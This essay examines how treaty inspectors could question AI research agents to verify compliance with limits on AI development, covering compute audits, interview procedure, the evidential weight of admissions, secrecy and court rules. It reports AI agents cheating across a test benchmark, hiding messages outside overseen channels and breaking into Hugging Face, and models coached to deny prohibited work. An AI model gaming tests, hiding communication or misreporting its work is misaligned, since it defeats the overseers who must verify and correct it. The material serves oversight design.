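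A test of this kind works well against a lab that substitutes an unrelated model, but less well against one that has trained the right model on a few hundred conversations about optimizers, since the original and coached versions may still answer nearly all other questions alike. The lab could also send recognisable test questions to the genuine model and the interview questions to the coached one. The inspector can make this harder by mixing the test questions into the interview. She also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and if she has one, she could question that copy instead.

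### Looking for missing runs

None of these checks finds a training job that the lab never logged. But the job still used chips, and if inspectors can measure the total computing a cluster did, they can compare it with the log. Write *M* for the measured chip-hours, and let logged job *j* have used *c*ⱼ chips for *h*ⱼ hours. The unexplained computing is

*U* = *M* − Σ *c*ⱼ*h*ⱼ.

*M* shouldn't come from the lab. The power sensors that Baker and colleagues describe could provide it, although converting electricity use to chip-hours adds some error.

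Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. A hidden training run on 2,000 chips for ten days would use 480,000 chip-hours, nearly 7 percent of the total, and inspectors should notice it. If the optimizer agent's forty small jobs each used 8 chips for three hours, they used 960 chip-hours in total, or about 0.013 percent. If the measurement is accurate to within 1 percent, the lab could hide 75 such projects within the margin of error.

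The sum also balances if the lab logs jobs under false names, or overstates the size of a permitted job and uses the spare chips for something else. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of logged jobs and check whether they take the time and chips claimed. But the sum won't include a cluster in another building or one rented from an undeclared company. The method is therefore good at ruling out big secret training runs at a known site but poor at ruling out small experiments, which are what a research agent does most.

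### What an answer can add to the logs

An agent's testimony still seems redundant when the logs are complete and genuine, and it is hard to check when the logs have gaps. A lab that doctored its logs has probably also coached its agent.

But even when a log is complete, people may not know what is in it. If the 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI averaged two million tokens each, one person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 65 working years to read them all. AI systems can read faster, but the investigators found that they make mistakes and side with the agents. Du and Chen cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, in which the best AI judges identified the agent at fault in 53.5 percent of cases and the exact step in 14.2 percent. OpenAI's logs had shown what its agents were doing for days before anyone at the company worked it out.

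An inspector can use an agent's answers to decide which logged jobs to check. Suppose a lab has logged 100,000 training jobs, of which 40 tested a prohibited update rule under ordinary names. If she examines 100 jobs at random, her chance of finding at least one of the 40 is about 4 percent. If instead a research agent names ten jobs, each with a 20 percent chance of being a violation, checking all ten gives her about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one, assuming the agent's errors are independent. An agent that is wrong four times out of five would be a poor witness in court, but its answers can still save the inspector a lot of work.

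Once the inspector has found the job, the job record and the code are the evidence, so the agent's reliability no longer matters. She could even follow up an answer the agent gave by mistake, or one a dishonest model gave before it recognized what she was looking for.

Answers can also point inspectors to other records when the logs have gaps. A lab's records are spread over many systems, and someone who deletes evidence of a violation from one may forget another. The optimizer agent might mention that it copied its loss figures to a shared chart, or that it ran three jobs on a cluster meant for testing because the usual one was full. Without those answers, the inspector might never have asked for the chart or the test cluster's logs.

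In the Hugging Face case, agents also left messages outside the main board, including in other parts of the package server and on an outside file-sharing service. The investigators had to search the transcripts to find them. It would have been useful to ask an agent whose context was still intact where else it had written anything, and the investigators could have checked the answer by looking there. If the lab has deleted a record that an agent names, a chained log will show a gap at that point. Without a chained log, the inspector has only the agent's word that the record existed.

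An agent could also explain records that the inspector has but can't understand. OpenAI's agents used their own vocabulary, in which "poisoned" meant that an agent had seen the solution to its task in a way it thought would disqualify it. The investigators mistook one agent's name for a stage of a project until their third visit. An agent that had used these terms could have explained them in a sentence, and the investigators could have tested the explanation by checking whether it fit other messages.

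Such leads can help prove a violation, but an agent that names nothing doesn't clear the lab. A coached agent could also name fifty harmless jobs to use up the inspectors' time. OpenAI's first set of transcripts shows how much can be missing when the inspected company chooses what to share, even if it is trying to help. A lab can also influence what inspectors see through an agent it trained, so inspectors should divide their time between the agent's leads and records they draw at random.

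## How an interview could be run and what an answer would be worth

An interview with a research agent should give inspectors answers they can check, and some idea of how far to believe the ones they can't. A workable procedure can borrow from proposals for checking other claims about AI and from the experiments on self-reports and concealment. But nobody seems to have tried a complete one, and the advice on the order of questions rests more on reasoning than on tests.

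Suppose inspectors arrive on the fifth day of the optimizer work, while the agent is still running.

### Before the first question

The inspectors first have to stop the witnesses from changing, so they have the lab pause every instance that worked on the project and save its context. They then send a hash of each saved file to the technical body. They also cut communication between instances, because agents can quickly agree on a common plan. In the OpenAI case, as Greenblatt (2026) summarises it, within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole ExploitGym test.

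Staff can prepare too if they know that inspectors are coming. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice "challenge" inspections at any facility in a member state, and the state can't refuse, but Scher notes that no government has ever requested one. A lab might reasonably expect that nobody would use a similar right against it. Scher also describes how the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, an arrangement that doesn't depend on surprise visits. A resident inspector at an AI lab could save the contexts of a few randomly chosen agents every week, so no particular day would be worth preparing for.

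Next, the inspectors need a machine on which to run the model. If they use the lab's servers, the lab can add text to the model's context that the inspectors never see. Baker and colleagues describe a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips that both sides can secure. The inspecting side supplies, guards and operates the equipment. The lab's side supervises how the inspectors use it, for example by confirming that the screens show only what they should. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a larger version, a data centre that states verify jointly and that can run computations while keeping the data private. They think that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Questioning one model takes far fewer chips, so a facility for interviews might be ready sooner.

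The lab hands over the weights, and the inspectors compare their hash with the one in the transcripts. From then on, the inspectors write everything the model reads except the transcript, which they should present in two ways. If they load it as the model's own context, the instance continues from where the work stopped, and the lab's original system prompt still applies, including any order to keep the new rule secret. If they paste it into a new conversation as a document, that order is only a line in the text. If the model denies the new rule when it continues the work but describes it when it reads the document, something in the context is probably suppressing the answer, and the inspectors can search the context for it.

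### Which questions to ask, and in what order

The inspector starts with a request that doesn't reveal what she suspects, such as "List the changes you made to the code on the third day, with the file and line for each." Then she asks what each change does, and whether any of them altered how errors become weight updates. She brings up the job that worried her only at the end, when she asks which update rule it used.

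An inspector's questions become part of the context, so the model's later answers depend on them as well as on the transcript. Once she has mentioned a new update rule, she can't tell whether a later mention of one comes from the transcript or from her. She couldn't undo this with a human witness, but she can return the model to its saved starting point and try a different order. Opening with a multiple-choice question may draw out false admissions as well as true ones. To decide whether to do so, she can give ten instances the open questions first and another ten the multiple-choice question first. Details that come up only after the multiple-choice question should count for less until a record confirms them.

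Inspectors should ask some questions whose answers they already know from the logs, such as which job crashed on the second night. Some of these could have a false premise, such as why the agent abandoned its test on a speech model when it never ran one. The false-premise questions show how often the agent invents experiments. If it answers 60 of them without inventing anything, its rate of invention on such questions is probably below 5 percent, since an agent with a 5 percent rate would get through all 60 only about one time in twenty (0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046).

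This only measures honest mistakes. A coached model can be accurate about everything except optimizers, so inspectors also need to ask a question whose answer they know and the lab would prefer to hide. For example, a whistleblower might have given them the record of one prohibited run. If the model denies that run with the transcript in its context, the inspectors have caught a false answer on the subject that matters most. The lab must not find out which runs they know about, or it could coach the model to admit those and deny the others. Harack and colleagues list "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. For an interview, that would mean letting both governments examine the software that runs it while the inspectors keep their questions secret.

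The inspectors then put the same questions to many instances of the model and to versions that the lab saved earlier in training. If 20 instances name the same job, they probably found it in the text, and if they name seven different jobs, the model is probably guessing. If an early version disagrees with the final one, it may be worse at reading a long transcript, so the inspectors should compare how well the two versions answer questions whose answers are already known. If they do equally well on those and differ only about optimizers, poor reading probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

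Finally, the inspectors check every answer against the transcript and records that the model hasn't seen. This takes time and raises new questions, so they should plan for more than one round, just as METR's investigators needed three visits to OpenAI. With a saved context, the inspectors can begin the second round with the same witness in exactly the state it was in before the first.

The lab might refuse to hand over the weights. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do, or as a violation in itself.

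### What an admission or a denial is worth

How much an answer should change the inspectors' minds depends on how often the models of guilty and innocent labs would give it. Write *V* for a violation and *A* for an admission. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

P(*V* | *A*) = P(*A* | *V*) P(*V*) / [P(*A* | *V*) P(*V*) + P(*A* | not *V*) P(not *V*)].

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the interview, the inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that the lab broke the agreement. The model reports a violation 60 percent of the time when one occurred and 5 percent of the time when none did.

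Suppose there are 1,000 labs like this one. Of the 100 that broke the agreement, 60 have models that admit it and 40 have models that deny it. Of the 900 that complied, 45 have models that falsely admit a violation and 855 have models that deny one. That makes 105 admissions, of which 60 are true, so an admission raises the chance of a violation from 10 to about 57 percent. There are 895 denials, of which 40 are false, so a denial lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent.

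If every guilty lab coaches its model, and the share of those models that admit a violation falls to 5 percent, then 5 of the 50 admissions are true and 95 of the 950 denials are false. The chance of a violation is 10 percent after either answer, the same as before the interview.

In practice, inspectors wouldn't know whether a guilty lab had coached its model. The table shows what happens when only some guilty labs coach their models.

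| Share of guilty labs that coach | Guilty labs whose models admit it | Chance of a violation after an admission | Chance of a violation after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Half | 32.5% | 42% | 7.3% |
| Four in five | 16% | 26% | 8.9% |
| All | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Even as more guilty labs coach their agents, an agent's admission keeps much of its value as evidence. When four in five guilty labs coach, an admission still more than doubles the inspectors' suspicion. A denial is weak evidence from the start and soon becomes almost worthless as coaching spreads. A lab that complied therefore can't do much to clear itself by offering its agents for interview, which its managers may find hard to accept.

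But even without coaching, 45 of the 105 admissions are false, so an admission alone is a poor basis for an accusation. Reducing false admissions would help more than getting more true ones. If better questions cut the false rate from 5 to 1 percent, an admission would raise the chance of a violation to 87 percent. If they instead raised the true rate from 60 to 90 percent, it would reach only 67 percent. The true rate matters much more for making denials believable. With a true rate of 90 percent, a denial would lower the chance of a violation to about 1 percent.

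Suppose the inspectors can confirm 70 percent of true admissions in the records, and that 2 percent of false ones seem to check out by coincidence. They would then confirm 42 of the 60 true admissions and about one of the 45 false ones. A violation would be about 98 percent likely after a confirmed admission. It would still be 29 percent likely after an unconfirmed one, which would justify looking further but not accusing anyone. Scher similarly notes that polygraph results may be useful for prompting an investigation even if they are unreliable.

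The probability of a violation after an admission also depends on how likely the inspectors thought one was beforehand. An admission would raise an estimate of 1 percent to about 11 percent, and an estimate of 50 percent to 92 percent. Interviews should therefore probably follow some other sign of trouble.

A lab might coach its model so thoroughly that it admits a violation only 1 percent of the time, less often than an honest model does by mistake. An admission would then lower the chance of a violation to about 2 percent, because nearly all admissions would come from innocent labs. Inspectors could treat an unusual lack of mistakes as a possible sign of coaching. If a model occasionally invents experiments when asked about data or hardware, but never when asked about optimizers, someone may have trained it to be careful about optimizers. Inspectors would need to ask a few hundred questions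 with false premises to tell such a pattern from luck, and the lab might have an innocent reason for the training.

### Why a hundred instances are not a hundred witnesses

If an inspector treated ten instances as ten independent witnesses, ten denials would lower the estimated chance of a violation in the uncoached example from 10 percent to about 1 in 50,000, which could be enough to clear the lab. Each denial would multiply the odds of a violation by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42.

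But the instances share their weights, so if the lab coached one, it coached them all. In the earlier case, where half of the guilty labs coach, 50 of 1,000 labs have broken the agreement and coached their models. Their instances deny violations just as consistently as those of the 900 innocent labs. However many instances the inspector questions, she can't get the chance of a violation below 50/950, or 5.3 percent. Three denials already bring it to 5.6 percent, and another million would lower it by only 0.3 points.

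Instances also share honest mistakes, such as taking a placeholder for a real result. Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, and they use a formula to correct for it. If *n* witnesses' errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent witnesses. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred instances are worth about nine independent witnesses, and no number of them is worth more than ten. For instances that read the same transcript with the same weights, the correlation is probably much higher, although nobody seems to have measured it in an interview.

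Questioning many instances is still worthwhile because it costs little and shows how much the answers vary by chance. Inspectors can learn more from instances that worked on different parts of the project, from another developer's model, or from an employee who was there.

### Compared with interviewing staff

Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's personnel. An AI system isn't personnel, so an agreement would have to name research agents to give inspectors the same right to question them.

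Scher expects an agreement to make restricted research a crime, possibly with prison sentences, so an employee who took part risks her freedom by admitting it, while an agent has nothing comparable to lose. But fear of punishment can also keep people honest. An engineer has a good reason to tell the truth if she knows that lying to inspectors is a crime and that a colleague may already have talked to them. Inspectors can't threaten an agent in a similar way.

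Employees' loyalty varies, and it can change when they quarrel with their managers, move to other companies or start to regret what they did. A model's dispositions stay the same as long as its weights do, so an agent trained to deny the work in March will still deny it in September. Likewise, a lab can't make a candid agent deny the work later without retraining it, and the hash of its weights would then no longer match.

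As long as its context survives, the agent can quote every loss figure, while an employee may forget them within a week. But the employee may remember for years that her manager privately told her to keep the new rule quiet, a conversation the agent never heard. A lab can also erase what an agent knew by deleting a few files, which it can't do to an employee.

An employee can bring a lawyer, and in many countries she can refuse to incriminate herself. An agent has no such rights, so any objections would come from the lab, most likely on the grounds that a question touches on trade secrets. An agreement would need to provide for someone to rule on these objections while the inspectors are still on site.

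The agent's biggest advantage is that inspectors can question it again from the same starting point. Once an inspector tells an employee what she suspects, she can't take it back, and by the next day the employee has had time to think and perhaps talk to colleagues. With an agent, she can go back to the saved context and change a single word. Suppose the agent admits to a test in 2 of 50 runs when asked "Did you test a prohibited rule?" and in 35 of 50 when asked "Did you test a new rule?" The word "prohibited" makes the difference, either because it sets off a trained denial or because the agent sincerely thinks the agreement allows the rule. The inspector can learn more by giving the agent the agreement's definition and asking again.

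Inspectors would do best to interview both staff and agents. Staff can better explain who ordered the work and why, and the agent can list what it did and when. Inspectors should question staff before showing them any of the agent's answers, since people tend to fit their memories to what they have just read. Interviewing agents could also make the staff interviews more useful, because a manager who invents a cover story for her team would have to make it match any answers the agents might give about file names, times and job numbers.

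### Keeping secrets during the interview

If the inspector asks how the new update rule works, the agent may recite it. This would harm both the lab and the agreement, which is partly meant to stop such methods from spreading. For most purposes, the inspector only needs to know that the rule existed, when the agent wrote it and which jobs used it.

The two sides could agree on the subjects and the form of the answers, and leave the wording of the questions to the inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose agreeing on a narrow list of questions for staff, but if the two sides agreed on the exact wording for a model, the lab could coach it on those questions.

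Limiting inspectors to fixed answers also caps how much can leak. Suppose they may take away only one of four answers to each question: yes, no, "the transcript doesn't show this" or "I decline to answer". Each answer carries at most 2 bits, so 200 questions can reveal at most 400 bits, or 50 bytes, which is about half a line of code. The model's full wording, which inspectors need to catch misunderstandings, would stay inside the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues describe the same choice for auditors in general, who could receive anything from a single verdict on compliance to unlimited detail.

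Someone still has to read the full wording and ask follow-up questions, and a human who does so will remember the secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could run technical tests of a lab's claims, since the operators can wipe an AI system's memory afterwards. An AI interviewer could likewise run in the same cluster as the witness, read the code, ask any question and fill in the agreed form, and then the operators would delete its context.

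Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI agents will be capable and reliable enough for such work, and they expect logistical and security problems. The witness might also try to manipulate the interviewer, and each government would suspect an interviewer that the other had trained. Each side could therefore supply its own interviewer, and the inspectors could compare the two forms. Wiping the interviewer's memory would also erase the transcript, which would be the best evidence if the lab disputed the result. The cluster could keep an encrypted copy that nobody can open without keys from both sides.

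The choice of human inspectors also affects secrecy. Baker and colleagues think a lab's government would trust a third party more readily than a rival not to steal information, but a new international body would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

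A stolen copy of the weights would be a far greater loss than any leaked answer, and it could be dangerous because the model can do AI research. Baker and colleagues accept that someone could get around a trusted cluster's security, for example through bribery, but argue that a lab already runs that risk in its own data centres. Putting the cluster on the lab's premises would at least keep the weights in the building. The witness also doesn't need tools or a network connection to answer questions, so the inspectors shouldn't give it either. This precaution matters most for a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

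### How courts treat statements by machines

If restricted research becomes a crime, an agent's answer could end up in court, where its legal status would be uncertain. American courts generally keep out *hearsay*, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as true, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (Yale Law Journal, 2017) argues that some machine output depends on the credibility of its source, much as human testimony does. Courts have treated such output inconsistently, sometimes as hearsay, sometimes as a physical exhibit and sometimes as part of a human expert's method. Hearsay is usually distrusted because the speaker may be insincere, unclear, forgetful or mistaken about what happened, and Roth argues that machines carry similar "black box dangers". A research agent may have all four faults, because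 it may be coached, word its answers vaguely, lose information in compaction and misread tool results.

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can cross-examine a machine. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) says nobody can, and concludes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. Welton (2024), in the Stanford Law Review, rejects the argument that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical and sets out how defendants could do it. Roth, in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, is more concerned that the rules offer too few other ways to test statements whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. Unlike a breath-test machine, a research agent can answer questions, so a lawyer could literally cross-examine it. But a calm and consistent answer from a coached model would prove little, and a lawyer would learn more by rerunning the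 agent and reading its logs.

The committee's proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A party offering such output without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. After mixed public comments, the committee rewrote the draft so that the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. In the accompanying note, the committee expects courts to consider which records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. An interview in a trusted cluster, with saved contexts and committed logs, should meet these criteria fairly well, but an interview on the lab's own servers would not.

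The draft also mentions that an opponent might discredit AI output by showing earlier inconsistencies. That would be easy with an agent, since a lawyer who could rerun it a hundred times would nearly always find a run that contradicted the others. However, the rule might not apply to the answers inspectors care about most. "I ran forty training jobs" is a statement of fact that a human witness could make without being an expert. An explanation of why a piece of code counts as a new update rule is closer to expert opinion.

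Rule 707 may never take effect. The committee decided in May 2026 not to move forward with it for now. The body above it agreed in June and sent the draft back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that experts invited to an October meeting struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were edging towards shelving the project.

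A treaty's technical body wouldn't have to follow American rules of evidence and could write its own. It would need a rule for cases where an agent admits a violation and the lab replies that the agent made it up. The body could adapt a two-step test from the committee's working draft on deepfakes, meaning evidence fabricated with AI. A party who calls an item fake must first produce some evidence of fabrication, and the other side must then show that the item is more likely than not authentic. In an inspection, the lab would first have to produce something that conflicts with the admission, such as a scheduler record showing that the cluster was down that day. The inspectors would then have to show from other records that the experiment probably took place.
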